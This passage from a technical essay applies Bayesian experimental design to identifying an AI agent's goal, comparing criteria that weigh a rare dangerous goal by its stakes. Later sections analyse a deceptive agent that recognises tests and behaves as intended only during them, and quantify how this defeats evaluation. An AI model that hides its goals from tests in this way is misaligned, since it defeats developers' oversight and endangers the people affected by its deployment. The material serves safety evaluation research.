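Golovin and colleagues tested a faster approximation on a problem much like identifying an agent's goal. They wanted to know which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between lotteries. They grouped all of a theory's parameter values into one class, so the algorithm did not need to determine a person's exact degree of loss aversion. In simulations with fixed parameters, the algorithm identified the right theory more often than a rule based on information gain. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did slightly better.

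Max-min designs can use the same classes by taking the minimum only over pairs in different classes. Merging G1 with G2 then gives the same design as removing G2 from the list, with 31% of tests on A and 69% on C. The worst separation rises from 0.039 to 2.77. Two runs of A and three of C are now enough to reach expected odds of 100 to 1 against G3 and G4, compared with 234 tests before.

The classes depend on the decision. If the developers only have to decide whether the agent is safe to deploy, G3 belongs in the same class as G1 and G2, and the whole budget goes to C. If they would retrain an agent that had goal G3, they need a separate class for it and should keep some runs of A.

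### When the hardest pair deserves the budget

A defender of max-min could reply that the design should keep testing G1 against G2 because that pair still prevents certainty about the agent's goal. This is correct if the task is to name the goal and every wrong answer is equally bad, since the hardest pair to tell apart then determines the error rate in a long series of tests.

The reply fails if knowing whether G1 or G2 is true wouldn't change what anyone does. Before any tests, G1 is twice as probable as G2, so someone who picks G1 is wrong 33% of the time. Thirty runs of B reduce the error rate to 26%. If the developers would deploy the agent whichever hypothesis is true, the lower error rate doesn't help them.

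Suppose instead that G1 and G2 call for different decisions, and that treating a G2 agent as a G1 agent causes a loss $L$. Since G2 has a probability of 0.3, knowing for certain which goal is true would be worth at most about $0.3L$. If 230 runs of B cost more than this, the developers should accept the uncertainty. If G2 were dangerous, $L$ might be large enough to justify the runs.

Some tasks require the experimenter to settle close comparisons. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider how to choose pairs of language-model responses for people to compare. They argue that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just find the best one, and they aim to predict the preferred response in every pair. To do this, they minimize the largest ratio of a pair's uncertainty to its margin (the size of the difference in reward), so many of the queries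 go to near-ties. Their analysis assumes that the smallest margin is above zero, and the number of queries it requires grows roughly with the inverse square of that margin.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured what close comparisons cost in a simulation of assistive robots. In each query, a simulated user tried a new control setting and compared it with the previous one. The program had to learn both how the settings affected the user and which effects the user valued. Park and Collins compared three ways of choosing the next setting:

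- The random rule picked any setting.
- The mutual-information rule picked the setting whose comparison was expected to reveal most about the user's reward function.
- The boundary rule picked the setting expected to do most to resolve a group of comparisons whose outcome was still in doubt.

On a test set with equal numbers of small and large reward gaps, the random rule needed about 958 queries to reach 10% error, the mutual-information rule 563 and the boundary rule 413. These are averages over 30 simulated users, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. When the test set contained only gaps of at least 0.08, the boundary rule needed about 50 queries. Including smaller gaps made the task about eight times as long, even for the rule designed to handle them.

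Noise in the users' answers explains much of the difficulty. It reversed a preference 24% of the time at a gap of 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04, 0.23% at 0.08 and almost never at 0.16. The boundary rule had its largest relative advantage at small gaps. The mutual-information rule did worse than random queries at the largest gaps. Park and Collins give no separate query count for gaps between 0.02 and 0.04 because they couldn't reliably estimate when the error would reach 10%.

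The extra precision didn't always lead to better choices. After 1,000 queries, the boundary and mutual-information rules did about equally well at finding the best setting in the full range, but the boundary rule did better when Park and Collins restricted four of the eight controls, in 210 different ways, and asked for the best remaining setting. One likely reason is that a restriction can remove the obvious best choice and leave several close ones. A distinction that doesn't affect today's decision may therefore matter if circumstances change. The study involved no real users, however.

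### Goals that agree in tests but not in deployment

Merging is unsafe if two goals lead to the same behavior in the tests but not in deployment. It follows from the framework of Skalse and colleagues that changing the reward for a move that is impossible in an environment has no effect on behavior there. For example, if no test gives an agent access to a bank account, the tests can't show whether it would value taking the money. Two reward functions that differ only on this point satisfy $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, but they could lead to very different behavior once the agent has access. The same problem arises if an agent recognizes tests and behaves well only in them.

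A threshold based on separation would leave this pair out, just as it leaves out G1 and G2. The developers should therefore base their classes on what each goal would lead to in deployment, which the tests can't show. A hypothesis that predicts behavior only in the tests isn't precise enough to classify this way.

If a harmless goal and a dangerous goal predict the same result in every available test, no number of runs will change the odds between them. The developers can build a new test, such as one with a simulated bank account, or decide based on the prior probabilities and the stakes. If the dangerous goal has a probability of 0.001, deployment has a positive expected value only when the harm from a dangerous agent is less than 999 times the benefit from a harmless one.

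## When a dangerous hypothesis has a low prior

A criterion can also fail on a pair that is easy to separate. If the agent in the running example has the dangerous goal G4, four runs of test C yield 8 nats of evidence on average, enough to raise G4's probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 4. But the developers only get this evidence if they run test C, and some criteria select it very late or not at all.

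### How neglect arises

As shown earlier, a test that isolates one hypothesis has a Box–Hill value of $d^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that hypothesis's probability and $d$ is the gap between its prediction and the others. When $p$ is small, this is about $d^2p$, which is proportional to $p$. If G4's prior were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, test C would be worth a tenth as much, no matter how much harm G4 could do.

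Replacing the Box–Hill bound with the exact expected fall in entropy, usually called *expected information gain*, doesn't help, because this is also roughly proportional to $p$. With probability $p$, the rare hypothesis is true and a run yields about $d^2/2$ nats in its favor. Otherwise the run mostly confirms what the experimenter already believed, so the expected gain is about $pd^2/2$. For test C this gives 0.002 nats, which matches the exact calculation. Information gain is still a standard way to choose queries. For example, Merker and colleagues have their robot ask the question whose answer carries the most information about the user's reward weights.

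In the previous section, with G1 true and average evidence from every run, the Box–Hill criterion selected two runs of A and about 46 of B before it first selected C. It selected C again only after another 108 runs of B. During the first 48 tests, G4's probability rose from 0.0010 to 0.0014, because the results counted against G2 and G3 but did not test G4.

The developers would treat an agent with goal G4 the same way. G1 and G4 both predict a score of 0 in tests A and B, so the early results would be the same under either goal and would give the developers no reason to run test C sooner.

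The actual figure can differ a lot from 46 because a single run of B is mostly noise. With realistic noise, the criterion reaches C within thirty tests about half the time. Whether anyone tests for the dangerous goal then depends on chance results from comparing two harmless ones.

Criteria that don't use priors won't neglect G4 because of its low prior, but they can still give it too few tests. Raw max-min gives C only 1% of the budget because G1 and G2 are so hard to tell apart, and an average with equal weights gives C nothing. Max-min efficiency does better, giving C a third.

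### Weighting pairs by their stakes

A direct remedy is to multiply the weight of every pair that includes G4 by a factor $s$, which represents how much worse it is to confuse G4 with a harmless goal than to confuse two harmless goals. At the start, C overtakes A only when $s$ exceeds about 260. This threshold is higher than the ratio of A's value to C's, which is 200, because A separates G3 from G4 and so $s$ raises A's score too. Once two runs of A have nearly excluded G3, C only has to overtake B, which requires $s$ to be just over 2.

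With $s = 1{,}000$ and average evidence, the criterion selects four runs of C and two of A before it selects B. That is close to what a sensible developer would do, but this allocation depends on recalculating after each result. In a plan fixed in advance, any factor above 260 moves the whole budget to C, because a weighted average of fixed separations always favors a single test.

The factor can be based on a loss function rather than guessed. Rose (2008), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrimination*, starts from a loss $L(i,j)$ for selecting hypothesis $i$ when $j$ is true. After the experiment, the experimenter selects the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss, and the best design makes this smallest loss as low as possible on average. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the experimenter selects the most probable hypothesis. Rose instead uses a loss that adds 1 for each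 real effect the selected model omits and $c$ for each spurious effect it includes. Setting $c$ below 1 makes omitting a real effect worse than including a spurious one.

The quantity Rose minimizes is called the *Bayes risk*. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) describes minimizing it as the classical objective of Bayesian experimental design, and notes that much of the field instead minimizes a general measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, without considering any later decision.

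In the running example, suppose withholding a harmless agent incurs a loss of 1 and deploying a dangerous one incurs a loss of 500. The developers should then withhold the agent if the probability of G4 is above about 0.002. Without tests they would deploy it, at an expected loss of 0.5. One run of C lowers the expected loss to 0.22, and four runs lower it to 0.03. Tests A and B don't lower it, because even if they ruled out G2 and G3 completely, G4's probability would only rise to 0.0017 and the developers would still deploy.

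To turn these losses into pair weights, note that a mistake contributes to the expected loss in proportion to the probability of the true hypothesis times the cost of the mistake. A natural weight for a pair, before any tests, is therefore

$$p_j L(i,j) + p_i L(j,i) .$$

Pairs of harmless goals get zero weight, since the developers would deploy the agent either way. The pairs of G4 with G1, G2 and G3 get weights of 1.10, 0.80 and 0.60. Test C then scores 10.0, compared with 5.4 for A and 0.03 for B. A pair's weight should fall as the tests separate its two goals, because once a mistake is unlikely, further testing can remove little expected loss.

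A low prior is a good reason to skip a hypothesis if the harm is also small. If deploying a G4 agent caused a loss of only 5, the expected loss without tests would be 0.005, and one run of C would lower it to 0.0049, which hardly justifies the test.

### Why not just raise the prior?

Raising G4's prior may seem simpler than changing the criterion, and it can lead to the same final decision to deploy or withhold. Multiplying G4's odds by 500 and treating both mistakes as equally bad gives the same choice as keeping the true odds and the 500-to-1 losses.

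But the inflated prior no longer reflects what anyone believes. The developers would start by reporting a 33% chance that their agent is dangerous. After two runs of C with average results for a harmless agent, they would report odds of about 1 to 109, when their actual prior would give about 1 to 55,000. Anyone who then multiplied the reported probability by the harm would count the harm twice.

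Inflating the prior also works badly in the Box–Hill formula. The factor $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter, and it falls once the inflated probability passes one half, so raising G4's prior to reflect its danger would eventually make C less attractive. A stakes factor has no such upper limit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unlike a prior, which is set for each hypothesis, it can also be set separately for each pair.

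### Choosing queries by regret

Robotics researchers have directly accounted for harm when choosing queries. They usually want to learn a human user's preferences, so the hypotheses are candidate reward or cost functions, and the harm is how badly the robot would behave if it followed the wrong one. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, call this *regret*. If $P$ is the best route under one set of preferences, its regret under a second set is its cost under the second set divided by the lowest cost of any route under that set.

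In each round, the robot shows the user two routes and asks which is better. To choose the routes, Wilde and colleagues add up the regret in both directions for every pair of candidate preferences, then show the two routes from the pair with the largest total. Two sets of preferences that lead to the same route have a total close to zero, even if their numbers look very different, so the method doesn't get stuck on harmless variants like G1 and G2.

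Simulations with artificial users compared this regret rule with one that maximizes information. In a simple driving task, the two did about equally well. When the driving task had more features to learn, the information rule made little progress after the sixth question, while the regret rule came close to the best route in most trials by the eighth. In a third task, a mobile robot had to learn how a user felt about it driving through 18 marked areas. The regret rule found the best route in nearly all trials after five questions. The information rule's average error was still about 0.15 after eight, meaning that its routes were roughly 15% worse than the best one.

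Improbable hypotheses can still be passed over. If users always answer correctly, the rule covers every set of preferences that fits the answers so far, however improbable. But in the version that allows for mistaken answers, Wilde and colleagues multiply the regret by the probabilities of both hypotheses. These are the Box–Hill weights, with regret in place of separation. In the running example, the product of probabilities is 0.18 for G1 and G2 and 0.0006 for G1 and G4, so the rule selects the second pair only if its regret is more than 300 times as large. The regret may well be that large for a catastrophic goal, but the developers have to estimate it numerically to find out.

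### Risk measures and what they leave out

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, in which the robot asks for help where its own plan might go badly wrong. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample many reward functions that fit the human's demonstrations so far.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable one.
3. For each possible starting situation, calculate how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward function.
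4. Take a high quantile of these losses, usually the 95th percentile, and ask for a demonstration in the situation where it is largest.
5. Stop when even the largest value is below a chosen safety threshold.

The quantile in step 4 is the *value at risk*. In one set of simulated grid mazes, a robot that asked about random situations needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring its worst-case loss below 0.01 as one that chose situations by value at risk. In another experiment, the human marked the good and bad parts of the robot's route instead of demonstrating one. The robot learned more per question with an information-based method, but that method took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the value-at-risk method.

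The stopping rule is attractive because it is based on performance, but a 95th percentile can miss dangerous hypotheses with low priors. In the running example, deploying the agent causes no loss with probability 0.999. The 95th percentile of the loss is therefore zero however harmful G4 is, and the algorithm would stop before the first test. A quantile above 99.9% would account for G4. So would the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, often called conditional value at risk, which is 0.02 times the harm.

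*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method and improves it in some respects. The goal is a "probably approximately correct" policy, whose regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The robot sorts the possible regret of each action into three classes (none, tolerable, too large) and requests the demonstration expected to reveal most about these classes, so it doesn't ask about the exact value of something it already knows to avoid.

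On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, a version that weighted situations by how often the robot would reach them achieved zero regret within 50 queries, while the value-at-risk method still had some regret. On an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the value-at-risk method did roughly as well as the new ones. Bajgar and colleagues also found that a rule that queries the expert where the expert's behavior is hardest to predict could fail completely. In a maze with a "jail" where all actions were equally good, it queried the expert about the jail every time and learned nothing.

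For a rare catastrophe, however, the new method has two gaps. It puts all regret above the threshold in one class, so a disaster counts the same as a slightly unacceptable mistake. And with $\delta = 0.1$, the target Bajgar and colleagues report reaching, unacceptable regret under a goal with a probability of 0.001 isn't enough to violate the guarantee. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.001 would put G4 at the limit of what the guarantee allows, but it would also multiply their upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations by at least 100.

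Statisticians outside robotics are trying to fill the same gap. Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, observe that existing criteria, including those aimed at predictions, cannot prioritize rare outcomes with serious consequences. Their framework lets the experimenter choose how much to emphasize bad outcomes at three stages: within the prediction for one quantity, across several quantities, and across the data sets that the experiment might produce. When they used it to place sensors for a model of water pollution, the risk-aware designs did substantially better than the design with the highest expected information gain, which was statistically no better than random placement.

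*Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) addresses a different risk, that an experiment that is useful on average may turn out to be nearly useless when someone runs it. Penalizing variation in usefulness would make the developers' evidence more predictable, but it wouldn't make anyone look for G4. A risk-aware criterion addresses that neglect only if its losses include the harm from deployment.

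### A separate limit for one kind of error

All these methods need a loss for every mistake, and developers may not agree on these losses. They can instead make the most important error as rare as the test budget allows. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2019), in *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing*, consider an experimenter who runs a fixed number of tests and must then declare a system safe or raise an alarm. The experimenter tries to minimize the probability of wrongly declaring the system safe while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. Inconclusive evidence counts as an alarm.

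The probability of a wrong "safe" verdict provably falls exponentially with the number of tests. The best possible rate, in nats per test, is the max-min value from Chernoff's rule when the safe hypothesis is in the lead, so priors don't affect it.

In their example, a system may have a fault near one of two sensors, and each reading from the sensor near the fault is wrong 40% of the time. Choosing a sensor at random for each reading achieves the best long-run rate. Always reading the sensor where a fault currently seems more likely achieves the same rate, but with 500 readings it made a wrong "safe" verdict about 20 times less likely than random choice did.

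In the running example, if "safe" means G1 alone, then G2 counts as an alternative, and the best long-run design is the one that stalls on test B. The probability of a wrong verdict is also an average over the alternatives, weighted by their priors, and G4 gets only 0.25% of the weight. G4 can therefore still be neglected, even though the long-run rate ignores priors.

Both problems disappear if the developers put the harmless goals in one class, as in the previous section, leaving G4 as the only alternative. The whole budget then goes to C. With a 5% limit on false alarms, four runs miss a G4 agent about once in 110 cases, and seven runs about once in 7,500. The developers don't have to estimate how probable G4 is or how much harm it would do, but they do have to decide how many false alarms are tolerable.

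A related version in Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra's *Active Hypothesis Testing* (2019) requires every hypothesis to receive the correct verdict with high probability when it is true. The experimenter may otherwise declare the tests inconclusive. The hardest hypothesis to confirm then limits how quickly wrong verdicts become rarer, so this version would also stall in the running example.

### Could any imagined catastrophe take the budget?

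Once harm counts, someone could always propose a hypothesis that is almost certainly false but would be so harmful if true that the developers would seem to have to spend their whole budget on it. This objection is correct for a weighted average fixed in advance. The whole budget goes to test C as soon as the factor passes 260, and a second, even worse catastrophe could move it all to another test.

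The objection is much weaker if the developers stop testing for a goal once they have enough evidence against it. Evidence measured in nats adds up across tests, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the odds they require. Reducing the odds on G4 by a factor of a million takes 13.8 nats, or about 7 runs of C on average. If the harm were ten times as great, one more run would usually be enough. The number of runs also grows slowly under the Box–Hill criterion with a stakes factor and recalculation after each test. Raising the factor from a thousand to a million increases the initial runs of C from four to seven.

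These are averages and the results vary, so the developers should plan for 13 runs to be 95% sure of getting the full 13.8 nats from an agent with goal G1.

This reply also assumes a test that separates the dangerous goal well. If G4 differed from G1 by only 0.2, as G2 does, reaching the same factor of a million would take about 690 runs. The total also grows in proportion to the number of dangerous goals that need their own tests, so ten of them would take about 70 runs even if each had a test as good as C. A test that separates several dangerous goals from the harmless ones at once is therefore much more useful than one would judge from its score for any single pair.

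A proposed catastrophe also has no claim on the budget unless it predicts something that an available test could contradict.

The logarithm is also misleading because using it means treating the predictions as certain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent with goal G4 would see through test C and behave as intended in every run. The developers can then reduce the odds on G4 by a factor of at most 100, however many good results they collect, because a G4 agent has at least a 1% chance of producing the same results as a G1 agent. Two or three runs of C provide most of this evidence. To approach a factor of a million, the developers would first have to reduce that 1% to about one in a million.

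### An agent that recognizes tests

The hardest case for any criterion is a dangerous agent that knows when someone is testing it and behaves as intended until the test is over. The ability to tell tests from real use is called *evaluation awareness*. It does no harm by itself, and a well-meaning agent may have it too, but a dangerous agent can use it to get the same test scores as a safe one.

Even partial recognition can be a serious problem. Suppose each score in test C is an average over many responses, and a G4 agent recognizes a share $r$ of the prompts as tests, behaving as intended on those and pursuing its own goal on the rest. Its predicted score falls from 2 to $2(1-r)$, and its separation from G1 under test C falls from 4 to $4(1-r)^2$.

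| Share of prompts recognized | Separation of G1 and G4 in test C | Average runs of C for a factor of a million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 691 |
| 99% | 0.0004 | 69,000 |
| 100% | 0 | impossible |

At 90%, the dangerous goal is as hard to tell from the intended one as the harmless variant G2 is. Raw max-min would give half the budget to C and nearly all the rest to B. With thirty tests, the fifteen runs of C would yield only 0.3 nats. Box–Hill would rank C even lower than before, and a stakes factor would have to be 100 times larger to make up for the lost separation. At 100% the separation is zero, so no stakes factor could make up for it.

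When Wilde and colleagues tested regret-based querying on simulated human users, pairs of routes with high regret were also easier to judge, because the users' answers depended on the same costs that defined the regret. In the simple driving task, users had a 94% chance of answering such a question correctly, compared with 84% under the information rule. With an agent that recognizes tests, however, the harm happens in deployment while the evidence comes from the tests, so the pair with the highest regret may be the one for which the tests provide the least evidence.

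*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reaches the same limit in a more general setting. It treats the choice of experiments as a game against an opponent who may change how the results depend on the truth. An unrestricted opponent can make the results independent of the truth, so every experiment yields zero information in the worst case, and the worst case can't help choose between them. The paper therefore limits how far the opponent may depart from the assumed model. If an agent may be hiding its goal, its developers need a reason to believe that such a limit holds, for example evidence that the agent can't recognize more than a certain share of their tests.

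Evaluators can check whether the agent can tell tests from real use by showing it a mixture of transcripts from both and asking it to sort them. Good performance shows that it can, but poor performance is less informative, since an agent that hides its goal may also hide this ability. A stronger check is to make the tests more like real use, for instance with real files and ordinary requests, and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

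Such changes can help more than a large increase in the number of runs. Reducing the share of prompts that the agent recognizes from 90% to 50% makes each run of C 25 times as informative, so 28 runs provide as much information as 691 did before. If the agent recognizes every test, the developers need another source of evidence, such as monitoring after a limited deployment or inspecting the model's internal workings.

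## Criteria between the average and the minimum

The average and the minimum are the two ends of one family of criteria, the *power means*. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger (1993), in *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination*, use this family to merge several measures of a design into one number. Applied to separations, with pair weights $\pi_{ij}$ that sum to one and an order $p$ of at most 1, the power mean is

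$$M_p(w) = \Bigl(\sum_{i<j} \pi_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}(w)^p\Bigr)^{1/p} .$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to the poorly separated pairs. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, $\prod \Delta_{ij}^{\pi_{ij}}$. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. With equal weights on the six pairs in the running example, test B's share of the budget is 0% for the average, 17% for the geometric mean, 80% for the harmonic mean and 98.6% for the minimum.

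### What the geometric mean guarantees

If a design leaves even one positively weighted pair completely unseparated, its geometric mean is zero, so any design that separates all such pairs, even slightly, scores higher.

The guarantee can be made exact when the predictions are fixed. Maximizing the geometric mean is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms of the separations. At the best design, moving a little of the budget to any test $t$ can't increase that sum, which means that

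$$\sum_{i<j} \pi_{ij}\, \frac{\bigl(m_i(t)-m_j(t)\bigr)^2}{\Delta_{ij}(w)} \;\le\; 1 .$$

No term in the sum is negative, so each term is at most 1. For the test that separates a pair best, the fraction is 1 divided by the pair's efficiency. Every pair's efficiency is therefore at least its weight. With six equal weights, each pair gets at least a sixth of the separation its own best design would give.

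This also limits the share a hard pair can get. If G2 predicted 0.02 in test B instead of 0.2, the geometric mean would still give B a share of about 17%. This is because multiplying one pair's separation by a constant multiplies the whole product by that constant, which leaves the best design almost unchanged. For the same reason, the geometric mean of the efficiencies gives the same design as the geometric mean of the separations. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger consider scaling the most sensitive issue in combining criteria, and they chose the geometric mean for their examples because it avoids this problem.

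The harmonic mean has no such limit. A pair needs a number of tests proportional to $1/\Delta_{ij}$ to reach a given amount of evidence, so maximizing the harmonic mean minimizes the average number of tests per pair. One very hard pair dominates that average. If G2 predicted 0.02, B's share would rise from 80% to about 98%.

With equal weights, the geometric mean divides the budget into 45% for A, 17% for B and 38% for C. That is reasonable for thirty tests, although about five go to a distinction that doesn't matter. But the guarantee depends on the weights. If they are the products of the priors, the pair G1–G2 has two thirds of the total weight and G1–G4 has 0.2%. The design is then 33% A, 67% B and 0.3% C, so most of the budget goes to a pair that thirty tests can't separate, and only a tenth of a run goes to the dangerous goal, G4.

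Weighting pairs by their stakes can fix this. Multiplying the weights of all pairs that include G4 by 1,000 changes the design to 9% A, 14% B and 77% C. A weighted average with the same factor would put everything on C, so the geometric mean solves a problem that earlier required recalculating after every run. Changing the order $p$ alone can't replace these weights, because $p$ controls how much the worst-separated pairs count, not which pairs are important.

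### Guaranteeing part of the best possible result

An experimenter who cares most about one aim can maximize efficiency for it while guaranteeing a minimum efficiency for the others. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger trace this idea of a *constrained design* to a 1971 paper by Stephen Stigler. In their example, the experimenter expects a quadratic curve between −1 and 1 but wants to be able to detect a cubic term. The best design for estimating the quadratic puts a third of the runs at each of −1, 0 and 1 and can't detect a cubic term. Requiring 50% efficiency for the cubic term moves the runs to four settings, with 30% at each end and 20% at each of ±0.32. The efficiency for the quadratic falls only from 100% to 94%.

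A *compound design* instead maximizes a weighted average of the aims. R. Dennis Cook and Weng Kee Wong proved in 1994 that, under the usual regularity conditions, the two methods produce the same designs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that varying the weight in the compound criterion produces the constrained designs. The experimenter can therefore adjust the weight until the design just meets the guarantee. Clyde and Chaloner (1996) extended the theory to Bayesian constrained designs.

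Gao, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for multiple objective optimal regression designs*, state the connection for any number of guarantees. If some design exceeds all the required efficiencies, then a design that meets them is optimal exactly when it also optimizes the main criterion plus a weighted sum of the others. Any guarantee that the design exceeds gets a weight of zero. The weights result from the calculation, much like the least favorable weights for the minimum. Gao and colleagues prefer to start from guarantees because weights are hard to interpret in practical terms. They find suitable weights by linear programming, whereas an earlier search method took exponentially longer as the number of aims grew.

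In the running example, suppose the developers maximize the separation of G1 and G4 but require an efficiency of at least 20% for G1 and G3. The best design is 20% A and 80% C. Thirty tests would on average separate G1 from G3 by 27 nats and G1 from G4 by 48 nats. The equivalent compound criterion weights the two efficiencies equally, but under those weights every split between A and C scores the same. The efficiency requirement therefore selects a mixture that, as shown earlier, no weighted average can single out.

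Guarantees for different pairs can conflict. The efficiencies of the three pairs that include G1 equal the shares of the three tests, which sum to 100%, so no design gives all three pairs an efficiency of 50%. A guarantee can also be wasteful. Guaranteeing 50% for G1 and G2 would take fifteen of thirty tests and yield only 0.3 nats.

### Asking for an amount of evidence

The developers can avoid that waste by stating how many nats they need for each pair. Let $R_{ij}$ be the *evidence requirement* for a pair and $n_t$ the number of runs of test $t$. The cheapest plan solves the linear program

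$$\text{minimize } \sum_t n_t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t n_t \bigl(m_i(t)-m_j(t)\bigr)^2 \ge R_{ij} \;\text{ for every pair}, \quad n_t \ge 0 .$$

If the tests differ in price, the program can minimize total cost instead. Raw max-min is the special case where every pair has the same requirement.

Suppose the developers want enough evidence to turn even odds into 100 to 1 (4.6 nats) for pairs that include G3 and into 10,000 to 1 (9.2 nats) for pairs that include G4. The pair G3–G4 gets the stricter requirement, and G1–G2 has none. The program returns 1.02 runs of A and 4.6 runs of C, which round up to 2 and 5, so seven tests are enough. Also requiring 100 to 1 for G1 against G2 adds 231 runs of B.

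The required factor of 10,000 reflects the stakes. With the earlier loss of 500 for deploying a dangerous agent, evidence of that strength for G1 lowers the expected loss of deployment from 0.5 to about 0.00005. The factor also has to be large enough to overcome the prior odds of 600 to 1 for G1 over G4 if G4 is true. A factor of 10,000 leaves G4 ahead by about 17 to 1.

Linear-programming software also reports how many more tests the plan needs as each requirement is raised. An additional nat takes 0.2 more tests for G1 against G3, 0.5 for G1 against G4 and 50 for G1 against G2. The developers can therefore see before running any tests that the last comparison is a poor use of them.

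Rounding every number up still meets all the requirements and adds less than one run for each kind of test. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give one run of A and 4.5 nats, just short of 100 to 1. If the total number of tests is fixed, rounding up may exceed it. For that case, Pukelsheim and Rosenberger recommend a method that John Quincy Adams devised for dividing seats in Congress among the states. It gives every test with a positive share at least one run, if there are enough runs. Applied to the max-min design with thirty tests, it gives 1 run of A, 28 of B and 1 of C, which is the best whole-number plan found earlier.

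A positive requirement can't be met if the two goals make identical predictions, or if meeting it would take more tests than the budget allows. With thirty tests and all three requirements above, reducing every requirement by the same percentage would be a mistake, because B would again get about 98% of the runs. Meeting the requirements for G3 and G4 first takes seven tests and leaves 23 for B, which yield 0.46 nats. The developers could also drop the requirement for G1 and G2 and stop after seven tests.

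**Expected and actual evidence.** The program guarantees only the average evidence. If a plan yields $\mu$ nats on average for a pair, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\mu}$. Five runs of C yield 10 nats on average with a standard deviation of 4.5, so they reach the required 9.2 nats only 57% of the time. To be 95% sure of meeting each requirement, the developers need 3 runs of A and 10 of C, nearly twice the original plan. If they can check the evidence after each run and stop once it reaches 9.2 nats, they need between five and six runs of C on average.

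### Counting the hypotheses that survive

Fotias (2026), in *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability*, proposes a criterion that neither averages separations nor takes their minimum. After an experiment $e$ with result $Y$, the experimenter reports a nonempty set $\Gamma_e(Y)$ of the hypotheses that survive. The best experiment leaves the smallest set on average, subject to a cap $\alpha$ on the chance of excluding each hypothesis when it is true:

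$$\min_e \, \min_{\Gamma_e} \; E\,|\Gamma_e(Y)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(k \notin \Gamma_e(Y) \mid k \text{ true}\bigr) \le \alpha \;\text{ for every } k .$$

The results may also depend on a hidden condition that the experimenter isn't trying to learn, such as the rock properties when the hypotheses are about the structure of an oil reservoir. For an AI agent, the hidden condition could be whether the agent recognizes the test. The cap can apply on average over these conditions, on average over the worst fraction $\delta$ of them, or in every one. A smaller $\delta$ moves the criterion from the average towards the worst case.

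Fotias's main theorem is that this criterion can disagree sharply with information gain. Suppose there are four hypotheses, numbered 0 to 3, and a hidden number that is 0 with probability 99% and otherwise 1, 2 or 3. The first experiment shows the sum of the hypothesis's number and the hidden number, modulo 4. The second shows the hypothesis's number but is wrong 3% of the time, whatever the hidden number is. The first experiment identifies the right hypothesis 99% of the time, so it has both higher information gain and higher average accuracy.

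Now suppose the error rate can be at most 5% for every hidden number. In the first experiment, every result is certain under every hypothesis for some hidden number, so the experimenter has to keep each hypothesis with a probability of at least 95% after any result. On average, 3.8 of the four survive. In the second experiment, the error rate is 3%, so the experimenter can always name a single hypothesis. With $K$ hypotheses and a cap of $\alpha$ on the error rate, the average number of surviving hypotheses is $K(1-\alpha)$ in the first experiment and 1 in the second. If the cap only has to hold on average over the worst $\delta$ of hidden conditions, the first experiment still does worse whenever the probability of a nonzero hidden number exceeds $\alpha\delta$, which here means for any $\delta$ below 20%.

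One benchmark had three hypotheses about how a simulated reservoir had formed and ten possible experiments for testing its wells. Across sixteen levels of restricted measurement, Fotias's criterion chose experiments that left an average of 2.520 hypotheses, compared with 2.658 for information gain. This small improvement sometimes came with more errors. At one level, the criterion left 2.378 hypotheses, compared with 2.763 for information gain, but its chance of excluding the true hypothesis in the worst 5% of conditions was 36.5%, compared with 11.1%. Both error rates exceed the intended cap of 5% because the thresholds were learned from too few simulated reservoirs to guarantee it.

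The criterion treats improbable hypotheses well, because ruling out G4 shortens the list by one, just as ruling out G3 does, however low G4's prior is. But it has no term for harm, so ruling out the harmless G2 counts just as much. With thirty tests, a 5% cap and results weighted by the priors, the best plan for the running example is roughly 3 runs of A, 22 of B and 5 of C. The 22 runs of B lower the expected number of surviving goals only from about 1.8 to 1.6. Fotias also uses the same cap for every hypothesis. A 5% chance of being wrongly ruled out may be far too high for a dangerous goal, though it hardly matters for G2.

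The developers could easily close both gaps by setting a lower cap for G4 and treating the choice among G1, G2 and G3 as a hidden condition within one harmless hypothesis. Only test C would then be useful.

### Guarding against a wrong prior

Some criteria keep information gain but allow for mistakes in the probabilities behind it. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) considers all priors within a chosen distance of the experimenter's own and maximizes the smallest information gain across them. At a distance of zero, this is ordinary information gain, and larger distances bring it closer to a worst-case criterion. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* has a similar parameter, an order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Fotias's cap). The criterion is ordinary information gain at $\alpha = 1$ and, as $\alpha$ falls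 to 0, approaches the unrestricted worst case, which can't rank experiments, as noted earlier.

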